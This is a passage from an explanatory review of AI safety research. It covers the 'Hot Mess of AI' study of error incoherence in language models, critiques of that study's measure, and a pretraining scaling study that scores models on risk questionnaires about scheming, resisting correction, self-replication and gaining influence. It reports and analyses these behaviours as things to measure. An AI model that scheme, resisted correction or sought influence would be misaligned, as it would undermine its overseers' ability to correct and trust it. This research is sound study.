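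The conjecture has a public date, but it gives only a direction and leaves a lot of room in how to measure coherence. Sohl-Dickstein and others chose a measure for language models in 2026. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9 and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error but an incoherence of 1.

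The clearest result was that errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, even though their accuracy was similar.

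Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task where networks imitated a step-by-step optimizer, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. The conjecture was about capability rather than size, so these results at best partially support it.

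#### The dispute over the test

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the paper's experiments. It also objects to the paper's measure of incoherence, which rates a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias as highly incoherent, even though the model almost never fails, and rates a rock as perfectly coherent. The essay adds that the small networks in the artificial task had a large bias because they lacked ability, so the bias doesn't show whether they had the wrong goal.

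A reply on the team's behalf accepted some of this, agreeing that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein defended the general approach, saying he expected measured trends in the kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

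Other critics questioned what the measurements mean. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that an explanation unrelated to the models tested would also fit some of the results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length but argues that the single measure combines at least three problems with different causes and remedies.

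The objection to the measure seems right. A falling share of bias doesn't show that harmful, consistent behaviour is becoming rarer, because total error changes too. Hägele and colleagues themselves expect bias to dominate if developers train a capable model on the wrong objective, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Hägele and colleagues' test provides little evidence about that situation because its tasks had clear right answers. It does support a narrower forecast, that repeated attempts at a long task will tend to go wrong in different ways.

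### Risk questionnaires during pretraining

A model's answers to questions about its own conduct can also change with scale. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models for the Marin project on three collections of text, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations each. They gave the models Anthropic's 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour and recorded the average probability of the risky answer. To compare one group of questions with another, they fitted the ratio of their losses to a power of compute:

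$$\frac{E_{\text{group}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}=\gamma\,C^{\Delta\beta}$$

If Δβ is positive, the group's loss falls more slowly than the baseline's. The baseline was a group of questions about self-improvement.

Scores for self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication rose with compute on all three text collections. Scores for scheming and resisting correction mostly stayed flat or fell. The table shows the change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

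| Training text | Scheming | Resisting correction |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM (filtered web text) | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron (web and synthetic text) | +0.02 | −0.39 |

These changes are tiny. Every group's score stayed between about 49% and 53%, so the models were split almost evenly between the risky and the safe answers. Even at the steepest slope in the table, 100,000 times more compute would lower the score by only about 2 points. The researchers fitted the trends to finished runs and didn't test them on larger models. The trends also cover only pretraining, and emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can greatly change a model's behavior.
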